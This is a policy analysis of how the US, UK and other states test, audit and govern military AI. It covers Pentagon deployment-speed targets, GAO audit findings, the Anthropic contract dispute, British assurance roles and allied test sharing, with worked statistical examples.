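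The measures of success make refusal less attractive. Seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network and the GenAI.mil platform, report monthly on their deployment speed and the length of their operational cycles. The CDAO ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact. It must also measure each system's use and its effect on missions, and future funding will depend mainly on those figures.

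The CDAO could count errors as part of mission impact, but the strategy doesn't require an error rate. Suppose one planning tool answers 10,000 questions a month and gets 500 wrong, while another answers 4,000 and gets 40 wrong. A ranking by usage would put the first tool higher, although its users receive more than 12 times as many wrong answers.

A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. In a sentence about removing "blockers", the strategy lists test and evaluation along with security approvals, contracting and hiring. This could mean either removing obstacles that slow testers, such as a queue for a range, or removing tests that slow fielding. Kane and Chaudhry read the Board's authority as covering testing, and nothing in the text excludes it.

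The Board therefore cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons. On a plain reading, it can waive the 2021 tenets, most internal test guidance and much of Directive 3000.09, because these are not statutory. The strategy does not require the Board to publish its waivers, so outsiders would not be able to tell whether a waiver let a team skip a duplicate security form or trials in fog.

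Some provisions should help assurance as well as speed. Each pace-setting project has a single accountable leader, which addresses Representative Don Bacon's May 2025 complaint that the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". Systems must also have open interfaces so that outsiders can replace a component. That makes it easier to compare suppliers and to go back to an old model when a new one performs poorly.

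### The department's case

The strategy treats military AI as a race in which the side that learns faster wins. Commercial models improve so quickly that troops using models months or years old would give up an advantage their own country created. It calls for operators to get new tools early and report back within days, so that updates arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. In a January speech, Hegseth complained that the department's staffing and committee cycles took months or years.

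Much of this is reasonable. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, agree that many of the barriers it removed should have gone long ago. Neither they nor GAO argues for returning to the old pace.

The strategy's weak point is its claim that being slow is riskier than being wrong. The strategy estimates neither risk, and it applies the claim equally to GenAI.mil and to Swarm Forge, another of the seven projects, which looks for new ways to use AI in combat.

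In June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, extended the same approach. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to carry it out and directed no money to it. It repeated the aim of deploying new models within a month.

### What a month allows

Thirty days is enough to test a model for one narrow use. Suppose two staff officers can each judge ten of a planning assistant's answers a day, or 400 between them in 20 working days. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 answers are wrong, they need to judge 299 and find every one right. Testing three separate uses to that standard takes 897 answers, more than twice as many as they can judge in the time.

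Each new model also brings more work. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department went from one authorised supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight in May. If each supplier released a model every three months, the department would receive 32 a year, and at any time two or three would be within their 30 days.

More officers could split the judging, and a shared evaluation system like the one the Pentagon requested in March would help with tasks that a computer can score. The month is therefore realistic only if the department prepares the tests before the model arrives and employs enough people to run them. GAO's second report is mostly about the people who do this work.

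### The October 2026 audit

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the department has applied its tenets. The audit followed a provision in a Senate committee report and ran for two years from September 2024. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Their projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

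| Question | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six had, four had not |
| Do the project's requirements align with the tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after fielding? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has your organisation set up oversight bodies in its guidance? | Nine had, or had started to |
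| Has it set up oversight activities in its guidance? | Seven had taken steps |

The six identified risks may be the most reassuring answer in the survey, although news reports presented them as a failing. Every AI system has risks in operational use, and a team has to find them before it can control them. The four offices that had identified none are more concerning, unless their projects were too new for anyone to have looked. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage.

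That excuse also applies to the answer on monitoring, but only in part. A team that leaves monitoring until after fielding may find that the drone has no room for the recorder. The four projects without matching requirements have a similar problem, because contractors build what the requirements specify.

GAO cautions against generalising from these ten projects to the whole department. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had chosen the projects at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with anything from 7 to 65% of all projects, or roughly 25 to 247 of the 378.

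Some answers described practical obstacles. A Marine Corps response said that the tools for applying the tenets were not available on classified systems. The Air Force reported that suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. That problem depends on what the contracts require suppliers to disclose, so more staff would not fix it.

### The people who were supposed to help

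The CDAO's Responsible AI Division exists to give such teams tools and advice. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts for it, of which three were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring that followed the CDAO's move to a lower level of the department in August 2025. By October, a Soldier Systems (2026) notice described a Department of War Super Intelligence Office that supports Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, and works "at speed and scale".

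The department's council for sharing lessons on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. Four of the organisations told GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they had during those months. The council has met since then, but without a charter to set its duties and meeting schedule.

Progress on the 2022 plan had also stalled. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares the audit with the department's own schedule, which called for finishing 56% of the 64 tasks by the end of the 2024 financial year, 76% a year later and 84% by September 2026. By April 2026 the department had finished 35 tasks, just under 55%, so it was still slightly short of the target it was due to meet 18 months earlier.

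Completing a task may only produce a document that changes nothing. GAO found that the CDAO had no measure of whether responsible AI was being put into practice in actual systems, although by then the office was measuring the speed of deployment every month.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed to both by email, but on 22 October a GAO representative told NPR that the department had not yet carried out either. GAO also asked Congress to consider enforcing two older recommendations. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes these as deciding which organisations have which AI duties and making someone responsible, with a deadline, for identifying the AI workforce. It also reports that an earlier GAO review named the department among agencies whose internal policies bar them from collecting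 lessons from AI purchases. Such policies fit badly with a strategy in which failure is supposed to speed up learning.

### Did the projects deliver?

The strategy gave the seven projects six months, until about 9 July, to hold initial demonstrations with their future users. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. They offered no evidence that the deadline was missed, and no official finding or major news report seems to confirm it.

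There are reasons to doubt that this is true of all seven projects. The department announced the launch of Agent Network in June, and GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users in July. The launch doesn't show that users demonstrated Agent Network, though, and the number of users doesn't show that GenAI.mil works. The department has not published results by which anyone could judge the demonstrations, but the strategy asked projects to show their progress to two senior officials, not to the public, so the lack of published results is weak evidence either way.

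The results the department has publicised are mostly about paperwork. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, on using AI to spend five hours drafting a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. The saving would be valuable, since the number of reports Congress requires from the department rose from about 500 in 2000 to 1,400 in 2020. But Michael was giving an example at an event, not reporting the result of a trial, and his figures do not separate drafting time from checking time.

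According to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, one team called an AI-written report its best in five years, but it was unclear how the Pentagon verifies such reports before sending them to Congress. Congress relies on these reports to learn whether programmes are working, so an invented figure could mislead the people responsible for oversight.

### Targeting in Iran

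The 2026 Iran campaign is the largest known use of AI in American targeting. Kane and Chaudhry cite about 1,000 targets on the first day and a total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days, the latter from Pentagon data reported by Breaking Defense. Citing a book on Project Maven, they add that the programme has since reached 5,000 targets in a day.

The strikes average about 340 a day, so the first day's pace in producing targets was not typical of the strikes that followed. At 5,000 targets a day, a single team working around the clock would have 17 seconds for each one. A force can employ many teams, so this doesn't mean that anybody approved a target in 17 seconds. But to give each target ten minutes, a force would need about 35 teams on duty at all times.

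None of these sources gives an error rate or reports how often a person rejected what the software proposed. The campaign is also poor evidence of the January strategy's effects. The *Washington Post* was reporting on Claude's role in the campaign on 4 March, less than two months after Hegseth signed the strategy, and the Pentagon had been building Maven since 2017.

### The dispute with Anthropic

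The strategy also ordered the department to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts within 180 days, and to use models without supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications. This put the department in conflict with Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to LB.ua's *Пентагон уклав угоди із сімома технокомпаніями для використання їхнього ШІ* (2026), which draws on an Associated Press report, Anthropic wanted contractual guarantees that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

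The department argued that it, rather than a supplier, should decide how it uses AI. Its spokesman said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. Unlike a supplier, an elected government answers to voters and courts. A commander also needs to know that a tool's terms of use will not make it unavailable halfway through a lawful operation.

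Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based the company's argument about weapons partly on reliability, saying that frontier models were not yet dependable enough to run fully autonomous ones. On surveillance, he argued that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that lawmakers had not foreseen this when they wrote existing laws.

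How much the guarantees matter depends on how much protection the word "lawful" provides. If statutes already prevented both uses, the guarantees would make little difference to the department or the company. But the main American rule on human judgement in weapons is Directive 3000.09, a policy the department wrote and can rewrite. A promise to obey the law is therefore weaker than a promise to keep the present policy. The department can reply that elected officials should be free to change policy without asking a supplier.

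President Trump tried to bar federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued and, according to Bot Mutiny, asked the full federal appeals court in Washington on 13 October to rehear its challenge. Refusing to buy from a company whose terms are unacceptable is an ordinary commercial decision, but the label also requires the Pentagon's contractors to avoid the company.

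On 1 May the department announced agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks. tportal's *Pao dogovor Pentagona i kompanija* relays a report that Google's contract permits "any lawful government purpose". But a source told the Associated Press that one company's agreement requires human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and requires that the AI be used consistently with constitutional rights. Those terms resemble what Anthropic had asked for, so the department and Anthropic may have disagreed less about the limits than about who had the right to set them.

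An "any lawful use" clause permits an army to put a model in a targeting system, and a supplier's ban forbids it, but neither establishes whether the model is fit for the task. To judge that, the army needs the model's error rate on that task. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September on a fast-tracked migration. The switch of suppliers has made fitness harder to judge, because every use that moved to another model needed new evidence within the same few months.

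### What Congress has required

Congress has asked for information more often than it has set limits. The defence authorisation act for the 2025 financial year requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a team from across the department to write by June 2027 a common framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing and security.

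That framework could supply much of what the strategy leaves out. But it is due 17 months after the strategy set its 30-day aim, and a supplier that released a model every three months would release five or six in that time. Until then, the department will have to judge new models by whatever standards each programme has.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons expressed concern in a letter of 21 September that agencies had put the adoption of AI ahead of "effective governance". Reed has called for clearer legal guardrails. A separate bill, U.S. Congress' *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), has been before the Senate, but it would be binding only if it became law.

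### What speed can be blamed for

According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), GAO conducted its survey between 12 June and 14 August 2025, at least five months before the strategy. The strategy therefore cannot explain what the survey found.

| Event | Date | Could the January strategy have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| The council stops meeting | Late 2024 | No |
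| The test office loses half its staff | From May 2025 | No, though the same Secretary ordered both |
| Three of ten teams don't know about monitoring | Summer 2025 | No |
| Seven of ten oversight posts are empty | February 2026 | At most in part |
| Eight suppliers on the most classified networks | May 2026 | Probably in part, through the "any lawful use" terms |

The empty posts have several possible causes. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that the department eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, and that from that February Hegseth had to approve any hiring personally. Offices that do no AI work could have lost people in the same way.

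A wish for speed may still have led to some of the earlier events, since a Secretary who regards checks as delay has less reason to protect the people who do them. But the stated reason for the cut at the test office was redundancy, and the council's long gap began under the previous administration. The strongest criticism of the January strategy is that it greatly increased the number of models that need checking without adding people to check them, when the department already had too few.

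The department already records how quickly each model reaches users, so it could measure the effect of speed itself. Comparing fast and slow cases after the fact would not be enough, because programmes will tend to field the easiest tools first and withdrawals are rare. If the department withdrew four of 16 models that arrived within 30 days and one of 16 that took longer, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided against the fast group about one time in six.

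As with drone software, it would be better to choose at random which units get the new version first. Half the units could receive a new office model on day 30 and the other half on day 90, and between those dates staff could grade a sample of work from both halves. Testing the second group's copy for two more months would show which faults the extra checks can find.

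## How do Britain and other states organise assurance, and who does the checking?

Britain was appointing people to oversee its military AI while the Pentagon was losing people who check its systems. By October 2025, 17 British defence organisations each had a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers do not test or certify systems, so the arrangement works only if someone else does and can report a bad result without losing the next contract or promotion.

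### From the directive to the first annual statements

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive of November 2024, JSP 936, requires each main defence organisation to appoint an officer to make sure that every AI project in the organisation has suitable assurance. The people in charge of medium- or high-risk projects must tell the officer about them. But the directive's ratings, which run from minor to critical, don't include "medium" or "high", so a team with a moderate rating has to work out for itself whether this duty applies.

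The directive is clearer about what must happen when a system changes hands. If Dstl develops the vehicle finder and passes it to the Army, Dstl's officer must make sure that the Army has people responsible for the software, and the Army's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. This is one of the directive's better provisions, because a weakness that everyone in the laboratory knows about, such as the finder's trouble with netting, is easily forgotten when a project moves to new people.

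The UK Ministry of Defence's October 2025 report summarises the first annual statements that 17 organisations sent to the Second Permanent Under Secretary. The organisations range from the Army and the Royal Navy to the Hydrographic Office and Sheffield Forgemasters, a state-owned steelmaker. A minority said they were not yet using AI, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics.

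The ministry called its progress "formative". Every statement listed a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff as the most significant problem. In some organisations, technical experts helped the senior officer on top of their normal jobs. This had worked for a few projects but would not work for many. The report favours dedicated teams, with a junior responsible-AI officer in each unit who can pass problems upwards. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, and those without the expertise to judge a supplier's claims risked duplicating each other's work.

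The ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. That may be true, but the evidence comes from organisations describing their own arrangements. The report does not say how many systems anyone tested, how many failed, or whether a senior officer ever stopped one. At the end, the ministry promises to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published version does not list them.

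The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. No revised edition seems to have appeared by early December. The more detailed guidance has been published in parts. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, which supports AI projects across the ministry, published an AI Practitioner's Handbook. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a lawyer's summary for suppliers, describes the handbook's templates, checklists and guide to who should do what at each stage, including when to refer a problem to someone more senior.

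The handbook's most useful addition is the system card. Unlike a model card, it covers the deployed system around the model and the risks that arise there. For the vehicle finder, the model card would give its miss rate, and the system card would add the laptop, the camera and the analysts. The handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote, so suppliers had templates for their evidence before they had full guidance on who would judge it.

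### Who owns, who oversees and who checks

Auditors use the three lines model to describe how an organisation manages its risks. The first line is the people who run an activity and are responsible for its risks. The second line sets rules for them, advises them and questions their decisions. The third line is the auditors, who check the other two and report to someone above both. The British bodies fit the model roughly as follows.

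| Role | Who has it in British defence | What they would do for the vehicle finder |
|---|---|---|
| Own the risk | Project teams, commanders and risk owners | Fly the 300 trials and decide whether the misses are acceptable |
| Oversee the owners | Responsible AI Senior Officers, the AI policy unit | Ask why the limit is 15 misses in 100, and whether anyone looked at dense fog |
| Check both | Internal auditors and, for safety, the Defence Safety Authority | Re-mark some of the flights, and find out what happened to the test team's objections |

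The model is valuable because an auditor has no stake in the project's success. Senior officers for responsible AI have a more mixed role, because the ministry asks them to champion ethical AI and help their organisation adopt it, as well as to govern it. An officer whose career depends on the Army becoming a leader in AI has some reason not to ask awkward questions about the Army's best-known project. The role is still useful, because someone has to make the rules work in practice, but this conflict is a reason to have a separate check.

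The directive only partly provides for that separate check. It requires teams to keep verification data apart from development data, and describes a separate team that uses the verification data to check the model. It recommends an independent ethics check for large projects and those with significant ethical risk. But it does not require anyone outside the organisation to repeat a test.

Auditors who examine only documents can miss important problems, and a small amount of retesting would make their work much stronger. If one in ten of the team's 300 recorded results were wrong, an auditor who re-marked the video from 30 randomly chosen flights would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. This would take a few days and require someone who can recognise a lorry in drone video, so the shortage of qualified staff affects auditors as well as project teams.

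Independence also depends on who pays the tester and who can replace them. QinetiQ was formally independent of the Nimrod project and still failed to do its job properly. A project that chooses its own tester can hire another after a bad result. If a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test, a project that commissions five separate tests and reports only the best has about a 23% chance of reporting a pass. A ministry can prevent this by having the risk owner or an auditor choose the tester, and by registering every test before it starts. The tester should also be able to send the result straight to the risk owner, and only someone outside the project should be able to end the contract.

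### A test service that coaches

The Ministry of Defence is also changing how it tests equipment in general. Its *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated on 30 January 2026, explains why the present approach won't last. Opponents can now watch test ranges by satellite and learn from live trials. British ranges cannot easily reproduce the jamming and interference of a modern war. Live tests of many connected systems are becoming too expensive, and equipment that changes constantly could need more tests than the ministry can run.

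The plan is to test throughout a system's life instead of at a single stage before acceptance. Testers would combine simulation, range trials, and data from exercises and operations, and store the results so that others can find and reuse them. The seven principles for the test services the ministry buys include realistic threats, automatic data recording, and compatibility with allies' facilities. Most of this suits AI well. For example, trial data from the first brigade to use the vehicle finder would be available when another unit asked to use it.

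The plan also describes a shift "from testing performance to coaching it". Early feedback helps developers, and a fault costs less to correct before a design is finished. But a tester who has spent a year helping to improve a system may find it hard to fail it, and the developers will have learned what the tester looks for. The ministry can keep the benefit by having one group coach and another run the final test, using clips the developers have never seen.

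Private companies already do much of this work. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, a January 2026 study by Karner, Knack and colleagues, reports that QinetiQ runs testing at 16 ministry sites under a long-term agreement. A company that operates the ranges is hard to replace, so the ministry has to be able to judge QinetiQ's work as well as buy it.

The Defence AI Centre has built a shared platform for testing AI models with the British AI company Advai and a government fund that invests in security technology. The Ministry of Defence announced the platform in November 2025 in *Launching the AI Model Arena*. Suppliers enter their models, up to 100 at a time, and the platform compares their performance, reliability, robustness and security on defence tasks. The Arena went live in March 2026, according to *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

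The Arena is meant to sort candidates before fuller tests, and it suits that purpose, but its scores would mislead anyone who treated them as final. Suppose 100 models would each answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, and each answers 300 questions in the Arena. If their errors are unrelated, the top scorer would get nearly 86% by chance. The winner therefore needs to be tested on new questions before anyone quotes its score. The ministry says that the Arena will ultimately give the same insight as more intensive reviews in much less time, but it has published no comparison of the two.

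The Arena also needs rules on conflicts of interest, since the investment fund that helped to develop it might own part of a company that enters. In its September 2026 brief on British procurement, CSIS still calls the Arena a pilot. It wants the Arena to have permanent funding, secure facilities for classified tests, and a way to use its results as the baseline for monitoring systems once they are in service.

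### Who checks the taskforce?

In June 2026, the government increased the pressure on these arrangements by setting up the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to get AI to the front line. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says the taskforce reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, and has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. The announcement also says the taskforce will work within "strict policies and assurance processes".

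Both statements can be true if the exemptions cover matters such as spending approvals and hiring, and the directive still applies in full. The announcement does not list the controls the taskforce may skip, or identify which senior officer for responsible AI oversees its work across the three services. Publishing a short list of the exemptions would show whether the directive still applies in full, without revealing anything about the technology.

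The government also promised an AI Expert Advisory Group with technical, ethical and operational members. Such advice can improve a project, but an adviser, unlike an auditor, has no right to see the evidence or report an unanswered objection.

The taskforce is still active. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced on 2 December that Arondite, a British company, would help the ministry run AI across its systems, including at the front, as part of work led by the taskforce. The contract comes from a £180 million programme in which companies keep the intellectual property they create. This is a sensible way to attract small firms, but the ministry's access to the software for later tests then depends on the contract's terms.

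### Buying the checks

A ministry that is short of experts can hire them from outside. To find out how well this works, Karner and colleagues held 15 interviews with people from government and industry between August and October 2025. Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in how defence judges safety and performance generally, but described defence's ability to assure AI as "nascent" and "not mature". One said that colleagues saw assurance as standing still and thinking about the problem, and valued it less than delivery. The sample is small, and some interviewees sell assurance, but their view matches what the ministry's own organisations had reported.

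The intelligence agencies, by contrast, do their own assurance, because they adopted AI early, when few companies offered the service, and they had the skills. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, built Bailo, a store for models and model cards in which every model goes through a technical review and a policy review. It has released the software for others to use. Working in-house protects secrets and builds expertise, but it takes years and can leave each organisation unaware of what the others have learned.

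Police forces instead paid the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. This gave the forces an outside opinion quickly, but each additional subcontractor makes it harder for the buyer to know who did the test and how.

Karner and colleagues also describe a mixed model that one official favoured. Government sets the criteria and thresholds, industry builds and assures systems to meet them, and government or a third party validates the result. This looks like the best fit for defence, because the ministry still decides what risk is acceptable and uses outside labour for the rest. The ministry needs enough in-house expertise to set a sensible threshold and to notice a bad test.

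The market can't yet supply that labour reliably. Buyers have no certification scheme to help them identify competent assurance firms. Guidance is too general for firms to know what to test against, and short contracts give them little reason to invest in staff with security clearance. Many testing firms specialise in frontier models, while defence needs help with a wider range of systems, including image classifiers such as the vehicle finder.

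CSIS proposes that the Defence AI Centre publish the minimum evidence for each of the directive's risk ratings. Civilian certification, once it exists, could then count as the first step, with extra requirements for defence. The model is Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate that many defence suppliers already need. CSIS also wants the ministry to buy testing separately from the system being tested, which would stop suppliers from choosing who tests their systems.

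CSIS also proposes letting the senior officer for responsible AI decide when a model needs routine retraining, which would blur the roles of risk owner and checker. Retraining changes the system, so the decision should belong to the person who owns the risk. An officer who has ordered a retraining is badly placed to question it afterwards.

### What an evaluator needs from a supplier

An outside evaluator needs more than a brochure and a demonstration to assess a system. The directive calls for much of what an evaluator needs, but according to CSIS, the ministry's standard contract terms were written for patents, designs and technical documents. They don't clearly cover training data, test data, configuration files or model weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

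| What the evaluator needs | Why | What Britain secures |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | To know whether a test applies to the version in use | The directive requires teams to control versions of the data that shape a model's output. Standard terms do not reach weights or configuration files. |
| Access for tests | To look for faults the supplier did not look for | The directive says contracts should consider access to data, algorithms and models. It does not make this compulsory. |
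| Data provenance | To know whether the model has already seen the test material | The directive requires a documented origin for all training and test data. Contracts may not give the ministry rights to the data. |
| Notice of changes | To know when to test again | CSIS recommends a minimum notice period as a standard clause. |

The ministry also has to keep its access if there is a dispute or the supplier goes bankrupt. CSIS recommends escrow, in which a neutral third party holds a copy of the model, its data and its settings, and releases them to the ministry if the supplier fails or refuses to cooperate. It also recommends requiring suppliers to name the other companies' models inside their product and the countries where the product runs. Without that list, an evaluator might test a planning tool in June and not learn that the language model inside it changed in July.

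CSIS would let routine updates, such as retraining on new data from the same conditions, take a faster route than changes to design or use. That is reasonable as long as the faster route includes a regression test, because retraining made version 2 of the vehicle finder worse at finding white lorries.

Data provenance matters even when the data are excellent. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. The Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* describes a database of more than six million detections of tanks, infantry, drones and other objects. Up to 12 British companies will use the database, which the ministry says is for developing, training and evaluating models.

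Those uses conflict unless someone divides the data first. Suppose a model misses 5 objects in 100 in footage it learned from and 25 in 100 in new footage. If half the test clips were in its training data, it will miss 15 in 100 in the test and just meet the army's limit for the vehicle finder, but it will miss 25 in 100 in service. Evaluators should therefore keep some of the Ukrainian footage secret. They should withhold whole flights rather than individual frames, because neighbouring frames of a flight are nearly identical. Footage recorded after the model's release would be safer still.

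Full provenance is probably unobtainable for frontier models, because their developers train them on vast collections of text and rarely publish what those contain. Yet the directive requires a documented origin for all training data, while in its letter of June 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence aims for assurance that can rapidly evaluate any model from any supplier. An evaluator can measure how often a frontier model gets bridge limits wrong without knowing what it was trained on. But testing won't produce the missing record, so the ministry will have to grant exceptions openly or change the rule.

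Access to these models is also insecure. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) observes that British evaluators rely on "trust and goodwill" for access to American models, and both are in short supply. Its remedies include mandatory testing. A law could require tests of any model that British forces use, but it could not easily compel an American company to hand over a model that Britain has not bought. A purchase contract can make access a condition of the sale, which would be harder to refuse if several allies asked for it together.

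The trade body techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* makes the related argument that control depends less on where data and computers are than on whether the buyer can evaluate a system under real operating conditions. Assurance companies would gain from this view, but the paper is right about testing, because the Army can't learn how often a model is wrong by hosting it in a British data centre. Hosting it there does help if the supplier cuts off the service, which even a perfect evaluation would not prevent.

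### NATO, India, Japan and Australia

Other governments have published procedures, and they differ most in where they place the check.

In 2021 NATO's members agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI, including reliability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. In early 2023 its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a standard for certifying projects against them, which it hoped to finish that year. The British directive still described the standard as under development in November 2024, and NATO does not seem to have published a finished version since. A certificate of this kind could show that a supplier had followed good procedures, but not that a model can find lorries in fog, unless it also came with a test for that task.

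India's framework is aimed more directly at evaluators. In October 2024 General Anil Chauhan, then chief of defence staff, launched a framework and guidelines for *Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* in the armed forces. It sets criteria for reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Developers and evaluators are supposed to work from the same criteria, which addresses British firms' complaint that they don't know what they are testing against. But India has published little about how evaluators have applied the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how often a system fails.

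Japan screens military AI early in development. Guidelines issued by its Ministry of Defense in June 2025 classify equipment with AI as high or low risk, depending on how much the AI influences the use of destructive force. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review, which rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons, and then a technical review. Early review can stop an unlawful project before much money is spent on it, but it cannot establish how the finished system performs because there is nothing to test yet.

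*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), a report by Australian defence scientists that does not itself set official policy, takes a contractual approach. It offers a checklist for all projects, a table for recording risks, and a formal assurance plan that contractors on riskier projects would write and deliver to the defence department. Making the plan a deliverable gives the department something to enforce. But the contractor describes its own risks, so a department without experts could end up accepting whatever plan the contractor submits.

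None of these four designs clearly requires someone independent of both the buyer and the supplier to repeat the tests. The American test office comes closest for major weapons, but its staff was halved even though the office is established in law. A legal duty to check therefore needs a protected budget, or at least a rule that the legislature must be told about a cut before it happens.

A government that adopts a framework of principles can also postpone choosing between holding AI to existing standards and revising those standards, a choice Goussac and Boulanin described in their SIPRI study. A project team still has to choose, because it needs a number for its contract.

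### What is known about China

In February 2022 Chinese state media announced new regulations for testing military equipment, signed by Xi Jinping. They cover performance tests, trials in near-combat conditions, and assessment once equipment is in service. On paper this resembles what Britain now wants, since testing continues throughout the equipment's life. The public summaries do not explain how the rules apply to AI that learns from data. In a 2021 position paper to the United Nations, China also called on states to improve their ability to assess the safety of military AI and to keep weapons under human control.

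The best outside evidence comes from Chinese experts' writing. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. The experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, and weak testing and standards for AI. Many doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for some of the uses military planners had in mind.

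These articles are weak evidence of what the Chinese armed forces do. Researchers everywhere describe problems they want funding to solve, and academics may know little about classified programmes. Most of the articles predate the recent generations of models. Chinese procurement notices show what units want to buy, and parades show what has been built, but neither gives a failure rate. China publishes no counterpart to GAO's audits or the British officers' report.

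It would therefore be a mistake to assume that Chinese testing is either careless or thorough. The British plan for test and evaluation lists as a risk that adversaries will accept more safety and ethical risk in their testing than Britain will. This may be right, but the plan gives no evidence for it. The assumption matters because officials use it to argue for speed. If Chinese systems reach units sooner but fail more often, Britain gains less by matching China's pace.

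### When one ally can rely on another's tests

Allies could run far fewer trials by sharing results. Ten countries that each flew 300 trials of the same vehicle finder would fly 3,000 in total, but they would fly 800 if they shared one set of 300 and each added 50 in its own conditions. The Defence Committee of the UK Parliament noted that AI systems will be most effective if they work with those of Britain's allies, and the June 2026 letter includes a promise to look for trials to share.

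British forces may use AI from another country, but Britain remains responsible for assuring it. The senior officer must first be satisfied that it meets British policy, with a statement of ethical assurance to support that judgment. The Ministry of Defence also applies British law to AI that it uses abroad. An ally's approval therefore can't replace a British one. For example, the United States has not joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, so an American legal review does not establish whether Britain has met its duties under Article 36 of that protocol.

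Britain can reuse an ally's evidence more easily than the ally's approval, provided it gets the results for each condition and not only the average. Suppose an ally has tested the same version of a system on 300 flights, with one lorry on each, and the system missed 22 of the lorries, or about 7 in 100.

| Terrain | Ally's flights | Lorries missed | Miss rate | Share of the British brigade's work |
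|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 200 | 8 | 4% | 20% |
| Farmland | 80 | 8 | 10% | 50% |
| Woodland | 20 | 6 | 30% | 30% |

The British brigade works much more often near woodland. Weighting the ally's results by the share of the brigade's work in each type of terrain gives 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 30, or about 15 misses in 100, which is twice the ally's average and right at the army's limit. This figure is very uncertain, because the 20 woodland flights are consistent with a woodland miss rate anywhere from 12 to 54%. The British team can tell from the ally's results that it needs more flights over woodland but doesn't need to repeat all 300.

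That calculation is valid only if both countries define a miss the same way, use the same camera and software version, and give the software the same job. Failing to detect a lorry half hidden by a tree might count as a miss in one country but not in the other. The British team should therefore ask for the video as well as the totals, and re-mark a sample, as an auditor would at home. It should also ask who ran the tests and who could have kept an unwelcome result out of the file.

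Secrecy is the main obstacle to sharing test results between allies. Countries are most reluctant to share the results their allies most need, such as the effect of netting, because a leak would help an opponent defeat both armies. If an ally sends only its successes, the receiving team should treat every condition missing from the file as untested.

Shared tests can also spread mistakes. If ten countries rely on one set of 300 flights and the person who labelled the video overlooked lorries under trees, all ten will approve software with the same weakness. The 50 local flights in each country partly protect against this, as long as a different team labels the video from them.
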